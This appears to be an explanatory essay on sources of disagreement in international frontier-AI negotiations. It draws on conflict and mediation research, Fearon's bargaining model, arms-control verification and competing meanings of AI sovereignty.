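# Sources of disagreement in international negotiations over frontier AI

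## What does it mean to ask what an AI negotiation is about?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies make. In international negotiations over frontier AI, governments, international bodies and companies try to settle who may build, buy and use these models, and under what limits. The parties describe their disagreements as matters of security, sovereignty, competing political systems, or a people's right to govern itself. Conflict researchers have sorted wars and border disputes into similar categories for decades, partly to find out whether some kinds of dispute are easier to settle than others. Applying their work to AI takes care, because people who say what a dispute is "about" may mean several different things.

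### Issue, position, interest and framing

The standard teaching example comes from *Getting to Yes*, a negotiation handbook that Roger Fisher and William Ury published in 1981. Two men in a library quarrel over a window. One wants it open for fresh air and the other wants it shut because he dislikes the draft. The librarian, as LitCharts, in its study guide to *Getting to Yes*, retells the story, goes into the next room and opens a window there. (The story is older than the handbook: Kluwer Mediation Blog's *To Mary Parker Follett an apology from a fan* (2021) credits it to Follett, an American writer on management.)

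The issue, meaning what the parties want and cannot all have, is whether the window is open. The positions are the demands each man makes, "open" and "shut". The interests, which the handbook describes as "needs, desires, concerns, and fears", are air and freedom from draughts. Opening the window next door serves both interests, although the first man never gets the window he demanded. This is why the book advises negotiators to focus on interests rather than positions, which is its best-known advice and one of the key points listed in the Program on Negotiation's *Books by Roger Fisher*.

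The story leaves out framing, which is how a party describes what the dispute is about. The man who wants air could say that stuffy rooms make readers ill, and the man who dislikes the draft could say that whoever sat down first should decide. The first man frames the quarrel as a matter of health and the second as a matter of rights, each probably with the librarian in mind. A man's framing doesn't have to match what he wants.

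In a dispute over a US rule that limits the sale of advanced AI chips to certain countries, the issue is who gets the chips, how many they get and how powerful the chips are. The US position is that nobody may ship them to those countries without a license, while the government of a restricted country may take the position that the rule should be repealed. The rule can be framed in at least four ways, and each seems to suggest a different remedy.

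| Framing | How a party might describe the rule | A remedy that would fit the description |
|---|---|---|
| Security | It keeps chips out of a rival's weapons and cyber programs | Proof that the chips stay in civilian use |
| Sovereignty | It lets one government decide what firms in another country may buy | Repeal, or a rule that both governments write |
| Ideology | It contains a rival political system | Little short of a change in the whole relationship |
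| Development | It denies other countries the means to grow | Guaranteed access to chips or computing power |

The rule in every row has the same performance threshold, license form, and list of destinations. The interests behind it are harder to identify. A US administration may want to slow a rival's military, protect the lead of American firms, or hold something it can trade away later, or all three. A government that objects may want computing power now, or it may mostly want a public reason to subsidize its own chip industry. The word "security" or "sovereignty" in a speech is not enough to tell which. The idea that negotiators look for the remedy that fits their own description is also only a guess at this stage.

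### Taking the parties at their word

Scholars of conflict have mostly defined an issue as the thing at stake. *What Are They Fighting For?* (Brosché, Raattamaa and Lonergan, 2025) surveys earlier definitions, including Kalevi Holsti's, in which issues are the stakes over which parties contend, and Paul Diehl's, in which an issue is simply what states choose to fight over. For the study of civil wars, the paper adopts a stricter definition of an issue as "a statement suggesting concrete changes to societal structures or policies controlled by other actors". Under this definition, a rebel group's demand for a new constitution is an issue, but a
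general call for freedom is not.

Researchers on disputes between states apply a similar test. The Issue Correlates of War (ICOW) Project's *ICOW Quarterly Review Methodology* allows analysts to record a claim only if leaders openly disagree over a specific piece of territory, river, maritime zone or ethnic group. A call for "a route to the sea" qualifies only if the leaders make clear where they want it. "AI sovereignty" does not count as an issue by either standard. A demand that Washington drop the license requirement for a named chip would meet the civil-war definition, but the ICOW rules have no category for chips.

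One objection to relying on stated aims is that parties may lie about them or disclose them selectively. Brosché and his co-authors accept that armed groups sometimes announce aims they do not hold in order to attract recruits, win foreign support or gain a bargaining chip. They reply that stated aims still reveal a good deal about a group's strategy and audience, and that outsiders who try to say what a conflict is "really" about often leave out the parties' own stated aims. Reporters often call the fighting in Myanmar's Shan State a drug war, for instance, but the United Wa State Army, which has openly acknowledged its reliance on the drug trade, has also long sought a Wa state within the Myanmar federation. Their example from South Sudan supports their argument less well. Outside observers generally assumed that soldiers in the main opposition force were fighting to make Riek Machar president.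 Interviews with soldiers suggested that most had joined out of bitterness and a desire for revenge after government killings in the capital. The interviews corrected the outsiders' account, but a dataset of leaders' official statements might not have.

In AI negotiations, the evidence on framings is much better than the evidence on interests, because governments and companies publish many speeches, strategies and declarations but keep most of their internal deliberations private. Observers can partly check a party's stated concerns against what it accepts in exchange for a concession. If a government defends a chip limit as vital to national security and then relaxes it in return for lower tariffs, observers learn something about how much it values that security. The trade doesn't show that the security concern was fake, since people often trade away things they care about.

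### The dispute categories and their original meanings

The usual lists of dispute categories come from research on armed conflict. Bercovitch and Lee, who studied mediation attempts in international conflicts between 1945 and 1995, use six categories: territory, ideology, security, independence, resources and ethnicity. They do not define these terms, and the labels vary between authors. Four categories matter most here because governments and companies use the same words, or similar ones, when they talk about AI.

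A sovereignty dispute involves rival claims to authority, usually over a place. For example, two states may both claim an island, or a government may reject another state's right to act on its soil. The closest entry in the list above is territory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Territorial Dispute* applies that label broadly, to competing claims to land or maritime zones, which may involve borders, sovereignty or control of natural resources.

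In a security dispute, one state's troops, weapons or alliances make another feel unsafe, and the parties argue over arms limits, buffer zones, bases or guarantees. In an ideological dispute, the parties stand for rival political systems and their values, as the communist and capitalist blocs did in the Cold War. In a self-determination dispute, a people seeks independence, as in Namibia's war against South African rule, or autonomy within an existing state. Disputes over resources such as oil, water and minerals form a common fifth category, which a quarrel over who may buy scarce chips clearly resembles.

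These categories were never clear-cut, even for the conflicts they were drawn from. A dispute over a single region can involve which state controls the land, whether the community there has a right to self-determination and where sovereignty lies. All three questions appear together in the University of York's *Conflict resolution in protracted territorial conflicts*. The distinctions also blur over time. In *The Structure of International Conflict Management*, Bercovitch and Regan examined rivalries that lasted at least twenty years and included at least five militarized disputes. They describe how concrete issues in such rivalries take on a symbolic weight that has little to do with their practical value. According to Jackson, Owsiak and colleagues (2022), in *Getting to the Root of the Issue(s)*, existing classification schemes leave out prominent issues and group unlike ones together,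 and theory about the role of issues has stagnated as a result.

A category also doesn't show how much a party is asking for, which Brosché and his co-authors call totality. A demand to overthrow a political system is highly total and a demand to release prisoners is not, though the same group can make both in the same war. AI proposals vary in a similar way. A telephone line for reporting accidents and a worldwide halt to the training of larger models are both security proposals, but it would be odd to expect the same chance of agreement for each.

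### Who negotiates, and where

In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build models at or near the frontier. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek and Alibaba. All of them need large numbers of specialized chips, and the supply chain for the best ones depends on a few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used AI chips. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. A dispute between Washington and Beijing over chips therefore draws in the governments of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

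States and companies hold different kinds of power over AI. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of a book on global AI governance, Chesterman (2026) points out that states control markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and, in the end, the firms themselves. But a few private companies make many of the important decisions, such as what to build, how fast, with what safeguards, and when to release it. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, puts more weight on governments. In his account, which runs to mid-2025, companies and civil society groups join the discussions, but states have the decisive say over the agenda, the negotiation and how commitments are carried out. He studies forums of three or more states, where one would expect states to be in charge. The two accounts are compatible if read as describing different stages,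 in which governments agree on a text and companies often have to do what it requires.

Besides individual states, the negotiators include blocs such as the European Union, which bargains abroad with a binding AI law of its own at home, and UN bodies, which convene talks and draft texts. The main venues are:

- the United Nations, including the General Assembly and agencies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union;
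- the G7 group of wealthy democracies and the OECD, a larger club of mostly rich economies;
- the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU;
- NATO and the REAIM summits (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), for military uses;
- the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023;
- direct talks between governments, above all between the United States and China.

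Most countries are absent from many of these negotiations. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate, which he helped research, that only the seven G7 members had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while about a hundred states had joined none. This matters for any claim about what "the world" thinks an AI dispute is about, because the published texts mostly record how those invited framed it.

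### Four steps of success

Suppose two governments decide to warn each other about serious AI accidents. Their effort could succeed in four senses. The first is that they hold talks, and the second is that they agree on a text. The third is that each government follows the text and sends a warning when an accident happens. The fourth is that at least one of them does something it would not otherwise have done, such as reporting an accident it would have kept quiet.

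Anyone can check that the parties signed an agreement by reading the text and the list of signatures. Showing that the agreement worked requires evidence that the parties carried out their commitments, which depends on some form of verification (checking that a party does what it agreed to do). It also requires an argument about what they would have done without the agreement, which is the hardest part. If a company promises to test its models before release and was already testing them, it will keep its promise without changing what it does. Talks that end without a text can still change behavior, if one side learns something in them that makes it more cautious.

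Conflict research has often stopped at the early steps. Bercovitch and Lee count a mediation attempt as a success if it brings a cease-fire or a partial or full settlement, and they score each attempt separately from the overall outcome of the conflict. Bercovitch and Regan define success as a reduction in violence and hostility, at least in the short term, although they also ask whether settlements last. Pospieszna and Schneider (2011) objected that mediation scholars tend to look at whether the parties signed a peace agreement and pay little attention to whether peace holds. Brosché and his co-authors cite research finding that more than half of all peace agreements collapse. They give the example of Sudan, where military leaders and pro-democracy groups signed a framework agreement in December 2022 and a full-scale civil war soon followed.

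For AI, the gap between signing an agreement and making it work could be even wider. Most of the international commitments Natorski describes are soft law, which is not legally binding, so a government risks little by signing one. A count of signed declarations would make AI diplomacy look productive even if no one had changed how they built, sold or released models.

### Prediction and fit

Some evidence suggests that the subject of a dispute affects its outcome. *Some Conceptual Issues and Empirical Trends in the Study of Successful Mediation* (Bercovitch, Anagnoson and Wille, 1991) found that the issues in dispute were among the strongest influences on whether international mediation worked. But analysts assigned those issues to the disputes, and their categories are different from the framings that parties choose for an audience. An open question is whether framings predict outcomes in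 AI negotiations. For example, researchers could test whether talks that the parties present as a matter of security get further along the four steps than talks they present as a contest of political systems, after accounting for what each side stood to gain or lose.

The other question is whether the categories fit AI. Researchers devised them for armed conflicts over land, governments and independence. In AI disputes, private firms control much of what is at stake, and a single rule about chips can fit four categories at once. The answer affects how to interpret evidence on prediction. If framings predict nothing, the parties' descriptions may be mostly rhetoric, or the categories may group together disputes that have little in common.

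## Does the subject of a dispute affect whether it gets settled?

Most research on this question has looked at mediation, in which an outsider helps the parties to a conflict negotiate. Governments and international organizations have mediated often enough that researchers can compare hundreds of attempts, and the historical record usually shows roughly what each dispute was about. The research covers wars, armed crises, and rival claims to land, rivers and stretches of sea, and none of it concerns AI.

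### What predicts successful mediation

The 1991 study by Bercovitch and colleagues used an original dataset of international disputes and a definition of mediation that later researchers widely adopted. Under this definition, mediation means that the disputants seek or accept an outsider's help to settle their differences without using force or invoking the authority of the law. A retired president who carries messages between two capitals is therefore a mediator, while a court whose ruling binds both sides is not.

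Besides the issues at stake, the intensity of the dispute and the mediator's strategy most influenced whether mediation succeeded. The timing of the mediation, the difference in power between the parties and their earlier relations mattered somewhat less.

The result for strategy makes the result for issues harder to interpret. Some mediators only pass on information and arrange meetings, while others control the setting of the talks. The most forceful, whom researchers call directive, shape the deal itself with promises and threats that only mediators backed by money or power can make credibly. If a directive mediator can make up for a difficult subject, then a low success rate for ideological disputes, for example, might partly reflect which mediators took them on. Bercovitch and Lee allowed for this by asking whether the effect of a strategy depends on the issues, on whether the parties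 belong to the same bloc and on how much they trust the mediator.

Bercovitch and Langley's *The Nature of the Dispute and the Effectiveness of International Mediation* (1993) compared 97 postwar international disputes and found that fatalities, complexity, the issue and duration best predicted whether mediation worked. Of these four, only the issue concerns what the parties were arguing about. A border war that has killed thousands of people over ten years would probably be hard to settle even if the border mattered little by then. Bercovitch and Langley used statistical methods designed to separate such influences, but 97 disputes is a small sample for this. Spread evenly over six issue categories, they would come to about sixteen each, and the deadliest disputes may well cluster in one or two categories.

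Research on civil wars compares subjects more directly. It distinguishes governmental conflicts, over who controls the state, from territorial ones, in which a group wants to secede or gain autonomy. *Dispute or Mediator* (Pospieszna and Schneider, 2017) reviews earlier findings that territorial wars attract mediation more often than governmental wars but less often end in a peace agreement. Agreements in territorial wars also run a high risk of collapse. Territorial wars are this literature's closest match to disputes over self-determination, and the findings suggest that the subject of a dispute can make talks more likely but an agreement less likely.

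### Tangible and intangible stakes

A territorial dispute may concern an oil field, a holy city or an empty rock. Researchers call the value that the parties place on the disputed issue its salience, and the Issue Correlates of War (ICOW) project has tried to measure it. *The Issue Correlates of War Territorial Claims Data, 1816-2001* (Frederick, Hensel and Macaulay) describes 843 claims by states to territory that other states held.

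The index combines tangible and intangible stakes in a territory. The three tangible indicators are valuable natural resources, a strategic location and a resident population. The three intangible indicators are whether a state regards the land as part of its homeland rather than a colony, whether it shares a religion, language or ethnicity with the people there, and whether it has governed the place within the past two centuries. Each indicator adds one point for each claimant to which it applies, for a maximum of twelve.

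| Salience of the claim | Number of claims | Led to a militarized dispute | Led to a militarized dispute with deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (8–12) | 402 | 53.2% | 39.6% |
| Moderate (5–7) | 356 | 34.8% | 18.8% |
| Low (1–4) | 85 | 17.7% | 7.1% |

High-salience claims were three times as likely as low-salience claims to become militarized, and more than five times as likely to turn deadly. Every claim in the table belongs to the same dispute category, so the category alone would be a poor guide to how dangerous any particular claim is, even though earlier research has repeatedly found that states fight over territory more than over other issues.

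Territorial claims that began after the Cold War had, on average, lower tangible salience and higher intangible salience than those that began between 1900 and 1945. Frederick and colleagues suggest that international norms may have made it less acceptable to take land for material gain while still giving weight to the wishes of its inhabitants. Only 13 percent of the post-Cold War claims had led to deaths, compared with 33 percent of the earlier ones, although one might expect disputes over identity to be bloodier. This comparison somewhat favors the recent claims because the data stop in 2001, giving them at most twelve years to turn violent.

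By 2001, 736 of the claims had ended. The two states negotiated an end to 34 percent of them, and the challenger dropped or renounced another 16 percent. Third parties helped end about 14 percent through mediation, arbitration or similar means. Conquest appears to account for only 9 percent, but many of the negotiated settlements formalized outcomes already decided by force. When Frederick and his co-authors reclassify those cases, conquest's share rises to 25 percent and bilateral negotiation's falls to 29 percent. A signed settlement is therefore weak evidence that the parties found the subject easy to compromise on.

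An earlier and geographically narrower version of the ICOW data contains 244 claims over land, rivers and maritime zones from 1816 to 2001. Third parties tried to mediate 132 of them (54 percent). Of their 532 attempts, 219 (41 percent) were effective, meaning that the parties complied with an agreement or settled the whole claim. Third parties mediated land claims more often than river claims, and high-salience claims more often than low-salience ones, but salience had no clear effect on whether mediation worked.

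The ICOW data can't show whether the dispute categories matter in general. They include no disputes about ideology or arms, so researchers can't use them to compare territorial disputes with ideological ones. They also exclude demands for a region's independence, as opposed to its transfer to another state, which leaves out most of what people mean by self-determination.

### Why success rates can mislead

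Researchers usually classify the subject of a dispute after it has ended, when they may already know how it turned out. The participants' own accounts can also change with the outcome. Pospieszna and Schneider give an example from the war in Bosnia. In September 1992 Lawrence Eagleburger, the US Secretary of State, said that the outside world could do nothing until the Bosnians, Serbs and Croats decided to stop killing each other. After the Dayton Agreement ended the war in 1995, President Clinton stressed the pivotal role of the United States and NATO. A researcher who relied on Eagleburger's statement might classify the war as a case of intractable ethnic hatred, while one who relied on Clinton's might classify it as a dispute that a determined mediator could settle. If researchers tend to put failures in the category that sounds hardest, disputes in that category will look hard to settle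 whatever effect the subject really has.

Many disputes also have several subjects at once. In the ICOW territorial data, 86 percent of the claims involve a resident population, 62 percent a strategic location and 47 percent natural resources. The project records each indicator separately, so one claim can count toward all three. If a study gives each dispute a single label, two careful researchers could label the same dispute differently.

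Mediators do not see a random sample of disputes, so their success rates can mislead about which subjects are harder to settle. Suppose a region has 100 border disputes and 100 river disputes, and that 60 of each are easy and 40 are hard. Mediators settle 60 percent of the easy disputes they take on and 10 percent of the hard ones. The neighbors settle all the easy river disputes themselves and bring only the 40 hard ones to a mediator, who settles 4. They bring every border dispute to a mediator, who settles 36 easy ones and 4 hard ones. Rivers look like the harder subject because mediation succeeds in 10 percent of river disputes and 40 percent of border disputes, even though the region has settled 64 river disputes and only 40 border disputes. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a selection effect that troubles this research. According to the University of Canterbury's *About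 Jacob Bercovitch*, some of Bercovitch's last work dealt with this effect by studying how disputants chose mediators for the hardest disputes.

Bercovitch scores each mediation attempt separately. This has the advantage that one dispute can supply both successes and failures, but it gives a long dispute with many mediators more weight than a short one. The 132 mediated claims in the smaller ICOW dataset had an average of four attempts each, so the share of claims that mediation eventually settled could be very different from the 41 percent success rate for attempts.

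Pospieszna and Schneider tried to correct for selection into mediation in civil wars between 1945 and 2004. Their two-stage method estimates whether mediation takes place and then whether it succeeds, and allows hidden features of a war to influence both. Intense wars and wars in a painful stalemate were more likely to attract mediation. After the correction, forceful strategies and mediation by several outsiders together were still more effective. Mediation proposed by a third party was more likely to fail than mediation proposed by the belligerents. This last result may reflect the parties more than the mediators, since belligerents who ask for help are probably readier to settle, while some who accept an outsider's offer only want time to regroup.

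### The bargaining range

Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* suggests that the subject of a dispute may matter less than whether anyone can enforce a deal. It reports that between 1940 and 1990, negotiation ended 55 percent of wars between states but only 20 percent of civil wars. When an outside power agreed to enforce the terms of a civil war settlement, negotiations always succeeded, regardless of the parties' goals, ideology or ethnicity. When no outside power did, they usually failed. Selection could explain part of this result, because foreign governments may be more willing to guarantee a peace that already looks likely to hold. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that ideology or ethnicity makes a war impossible to settle.

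James Fearon, an American political scientist, developed the best-known theory of why enforcement matters so much. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war destroys lives and resources. If two governments could foresee roughly how a war would end, both would do better to agree on that result beforehand and avoid those losses. Fearon therefore asks what stops them. A deal that both prefer should exist even when each side hopes to gain from war, so that hope alone doesn't explain why they fight.

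In his model, states A and B are in dispute over something worth 1 in total. A peaceful deal gives A a share x and leaves B with 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and fighting costs them c_A and c_B. On average, then, A can expect p − c_A from fighting, and B can expect 1 − p − c_B. A will accept any share at least as large as p − c_A. B will accept a deal if 1 − x is at least 1 − p − c_B, which means that x can be no larger than p + c_B. Both sides therefore accept any share that satisfies

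p − c_A ≤ x ≤ p + c_B

Suppose that A has a 60 percent chance of prevailing (p = 0.6), and that fighting would cost A 0.1 and B 0.15, measured as shares of what is in dispute. A then needs at least 0.5 (0.6 − 0.1), and B will concede up to 0.75 (0.6 + 0.15). Both sides will accept any division between these two points, which is called the bargaining range. Its width, 0.25, is the sum of the two sides' costs, because those costs are what they save by agreeing. These figures, like those in the worked examples below, are illustrative.

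Fearon assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling, that the thing in dispute can be divided, and that each side has some true probability of winning a war. His model doesn't include the category of the dispute, but how much the parties value the prize matters because the costs of war are relative to that value. If the prize were worth twice as much to both sides and the war did the same damage, each cost in the formula would be half as large, and the range would shrink to between 0.55 and 0.675. This fits the ICOW finding that states fight more often over high-salience territory, although the model doesn't predict war as long as any range remains.

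So far the model only shows that a deal should exist, but two kinds of problem can prevent the parties from reaching it. One is that each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and has reasons to exaggerate or conceal them. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. Japan had much better information about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the war plan would have helped Russia counter it.

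The other is a commitment problem, in which the parties can see a deal worth making but can't trust each other to keep it. One version arises when attacking first brings a large advantage. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each shoot the other in the back if they could. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to.

The table applies these ideas to the same starting figures. In the third row, B wrongly believes that A has only a 30 percent chance. In the last row, A's chance is 75 percent if A attacks first and 45 percent if B does.

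| Situation | Least that A accepts | Most that B concedes | Is there a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.50 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Prize worth twice as much | 0.55 | 0.675 | Yes, in a narrower range |
| B underestimates A | 0.50 | 0.45 | Yes, but B does not see it |
| Large advantage from striking first | 0.65 | 0.60 | None that both would keep |

Fearon later extended the argument beyond war. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), he argued that states trying to cooperate on trade, finance or arms control all have to agree on terms and then enforce them. A long relationship makes enforcement easier, because each side can punish cheating later, but it can also make governments bargain harder, because they expect to live with the terms for years.

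### When the prize cannot be divided

The parties can settle only if they can choose a share within the range. Suppose A can get only everything (x = 1) or nothing (x = 0). With the starting figures, A rejects 0 because it expects 0.5 from fighting, and B rejects 1 because it would get nothing, when it expects 0.25 from fighting. Both would accept a deal between 0.5 and 0.75, but no such deal is available.

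Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that many disputes are like this. The parties can often divide something else. If A took the whole prize and paid B an amount worth between 0.25 and 0.5, both would do at least as well as by fighting. European princes bought, sold and partitioned land, and the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. A lottery that gave A the prize with a probability between 0.5 and 0.75 would also work in theory, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

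When states don't find such compromises, Fearon thinks the cause is usually domestic politics or custom rather than the nature of the thing in dispute. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Two candidates could in principle have taken turns, but alternating kings would have broken so many conventions that no government could have made the arrangement work domestically. Nationalism also kept leaders in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries from trading land as freely as earlier rulers had.

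If indivisibility comes from politics, the way leaders describe a dispute could help produce it. A government that has told its public for years that an island is sacred will find it harder to sell half of it. Framing would then affect whether a dispute gets settled, although Fearon's examples only illustrate this possibility and don't measure how often it happens.

### When one side is gaining power

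The commitment problem that Fearon considers most important in practice arises when the balance of power is about to shift. Suppose A is growing stronger. B might accept a deal now, but it knows that A will be able to demand better terms later. A could promise not to, and both might be better off if B could believe the promise, but nobody can hold A to it.

To show when this leads to war, Fearon repeats the bargaining over many periods. In each period, A makes a demand and B either accepts it or fights. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ in the first period and rises to p₂ in the second, where it stays. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on, and B bears the cost c_B only once. The discount factor δ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how much the parties value the next period compared with the present one, so a prize worth 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total.

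If B attacks at once, it can expect

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c_B

If B waits, the most that A can offer is the entire prize in the first period, which is worth 1 to B. From the second period on, A will use its new strength to demand as much as B will bear. B then gets exactly what a war at that point would be worth, and no more. Seen from the first period, waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c_B]

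B prefers to attack if the first expression is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and canceling the terms they share leaves

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

If δ = 0.9 and c_B stays at 0.15, the right side is 0.0015. If A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.6 to 0.9, the left side is 0.81 − 0.6 = 0.21, so the condition holds and B attacks. B expects 3.85 from fighting now and at most about 1.77 from waiting, even if A hands over everything in the first period. If A's chance will rise only to 0.65, the left side is 0.585 − 0.6 = −0.015, so the condition fails and A can offer B enough to prevent an attack. With these figures, B attacks if A's future chance of winning exceeds about 0.67.

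In this model, B understands A's motives perfectly. It fears the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, not a later attack by A. Fearon sees some of this in 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have gained by promising not to press too hard in the Balkans, but Austria could not have enforced the promise later. Fearon thinks this reasoning made Berlin more willing to risk war, but he doesn't claim that it caused the war by itself.

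Sometimes the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because its leaders believed he would use the islands to press for more, and a damaging war followed. On Fearon's reading, the obstacle was that a small concession could have weakened Finland in every later negotiation, although from outside the islands might have looked indivisible. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism operates in preventive wars, first-strike advantages and disputes over sources of power, including the one over Czechoslovakia in 1938.

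The subject of a dispute still matters in this account, but the features that affect settlement do not match the usual categories. A strategic island and a poor, empty one are both territory, yet only control of the strategic one changes who would win the next war. If this account is right, studies that compare success rates by category use a rough proxy for what drives the outcome.

Fearon's theory also has limits as a guide to particular cases. He concedes that states always have secrets and lack a world government to enforce their promises, so neither fact can explain why one dispute ends in war and another doesn't. Researchers also need to know specifics such as how fast power is shifting and how much harm a war would do. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) goes further, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. On this view, explaining why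 a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. That would limit how well any factor, including the dispute categories, can predict war.

### Inspection and arms control

Two rivals worried about shifting power could agree to limit their weapons and check on each other, but Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the need for checking often prevents a deal. An inspection thorough enough to show state B that state A is keeping its promises may also show B where A's forces are and how to destroy them. A lighter inspection would keep A safe but leave B unable to tell whether A was cheating. For some weapons, no level of inspection is both enough for B and tolerable for A, so the rivals keep arming even though both would prefer a limit.

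Japan faced a similar difficulty in 1904 because it could not prove its strength without giving some of it away. In the starting example, suppose that B learned enough from an inspection to cut A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.4. The bargaining range would shift from 0.5–0.75 to 0.3–0.55. A would have given up about a fifth of the prize to reassure B, and it might reasonably refuse to do so.

How bad this trade-off is depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points to two features of technologies with both military and civilian uses. The first is how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart. An observer can count battleships from a distance because they look nothing like freighters, but if the two uses look alike, inspectors have to examine the equipment closely. The second is how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. If it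 is everywhere, inspectors need access to many more sites, and each visit may expose military or commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement. Limits are hardest to negotiate when a technology is widespread and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Computing hardware seems to fit both conditions, and a data center looks much the same from outside whether its owner is designing drugs or weapons.

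## What do states mean when they call AI a matter of sovereignty?

Governments make different demands when they call AI a matter of sovereignty. Some don't want a foreign body to write their rules, some want to stop relying on foreign suppliers, and some want assurance that another government won't cut them off from the best models. A deal that meets one of these demands can make another harder to meet.

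### Krasner's four kinds of sovereignty

The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Sovereignty* (1999) that people use the word in four ways. Interdependence sovereignty is a government's ability to control what crosses its borders, including goods, people, money and data. Domestic sovereignty refers to how public authority is organized inside a state and how effectively it controls what happens there. Westphalian sovereignty, named after the 1648 Peace of Westphalia, means that outsiders have no authority over a state's territory. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states, which lets a government sign treaties and join organizations as an equal.

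A state can have some of these without the others. Taiwan governs itself effectively although few states recognize it, while the government of a collapsed state may keep its UN seat without controlling its capital. Krasner also distinguished authority, the right to make a decision, from control, the ability to put it into effect. Westphalian and international legal sovereignty concern authority, interdependence sovereignty concerns control, and domestic sovereignty involves both. A government may therefore have the legal authority to regulate an AI model but lose the use of it if the supplier withdraws it.

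Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, use the four kinds to sort what governments say about AI.

| Kind of sovereignty | What the state claims | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | Control over what crosses its borders | South Korea's investigation of DeepSeek for sending user data abroad |
| Domestic | Effective authority at home | Public control over data and infrastructure |
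| Westphalian | Freedom from outside authority | National language models that don't repeat foreign views |
| International legal | Recognition as an equal | An AI guide for small states that Singapore and Rwanda produced for a group of 108 countries |

The last two rows use Krasner's terms more loosely than he did. The Westphalian example comes partly from South Korea, where OpenAI's GPT-4 caused offense by describing the Dokdo islands as disputed with Japan. Such an answer may influence what Koreans believe, but it gives OpenAI no authority over them. Working with other countries on AI isn't quite recognition either, since nobody doubts that Rwanda is a state. The typology works better for the demands governments make of each other.

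### Freedom from outside rules

On November 19, 2026, President Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Daily Sabah reported that he also said the technology had some bad elements and needed careful management. His reasons were largely economic. In the longer extracts in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, he called AI the greatest technological change since the Industrial Revolution and the United States the world leader in it. But by calling regulation "globalist", he was also objecting to who makes the rules, which is a Westphalian claim in Krasner's terms.

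In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. He said the independence and sovereignty of nations were among the things that would lead to a good future with the technology.

China also appeals to sovereignty, but it draws a different conclusion about global rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asks countries and companies to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell AI to. It opposes using AI to interfere in other states' internal affairs. It also objects to exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, which describes US chip controls without naming them. Yet it supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. In the summer of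 2026 Xi Jinping called for more laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control.

The two positions probably reflect, in part, each country's situation. The United States leads in frontier AI and would have the most to lose from common limits. China would gain from rules against technology blockades, and it can expect more support in a body where most members are developing countries. Neither position follows from sovereignty alone. Canada also guards its sovereignty, but its prime minister, Mark Carney, told the same APEC meeting that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk".

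### Freedom from dependence

A government can reject all outside rules and still depend on outsiders for its technology. "Sovereign AI" programs try to reduce that dependence. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) treats sovereignty as a matter of degree and divides it into four parts: data, computing power, models, and norms. Norms here means how well AI systems reflect local languages and values. Singh and Sengupta work for Accenture, a consulting firm, but write in a personal capacity.

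AI sovereignty programs vary a good deal. The European Commission has called for public and private investment to reduce reliance on outside providers of AI and cloud services. India's government is spending about $1.14 billion on the IndiaAI Mission, which builds national computing capacity and supports multilingual tools from private firms such as Sarvam AI. Saudi Arabia has set up a state-backed company, HUMAIN, to develop Arabic models. The United Arab Emirates is working with Microsoft and the company Core42 on a sovereign cloud for its government.

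| Layer | What a national program can control | What usually stays in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Where data centers go and who may use them | Chip design, mostly American, and manufacture, mostly in Taiwan and South Korea |
| Cloud services | Where data sit and how they are encrypted | An American provider's power to cut off service, and its duties under US law |
| Models | Training data, languages and local adaptation | Access to the most capable closed models |

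Cloud computing is the clearest example of a program that can meet its own goals and still leave a state dependent on foreign companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two thirds of the world market, according to Yew and colleagues, and Amazon and Microsoft offer "sovereign" clouds that keep European data inside Europe. These clouds give European governments more control over the flow of data across their borders. But American companies still run them, and a US law, the CLOUD Act, can require those companies to hand over data.

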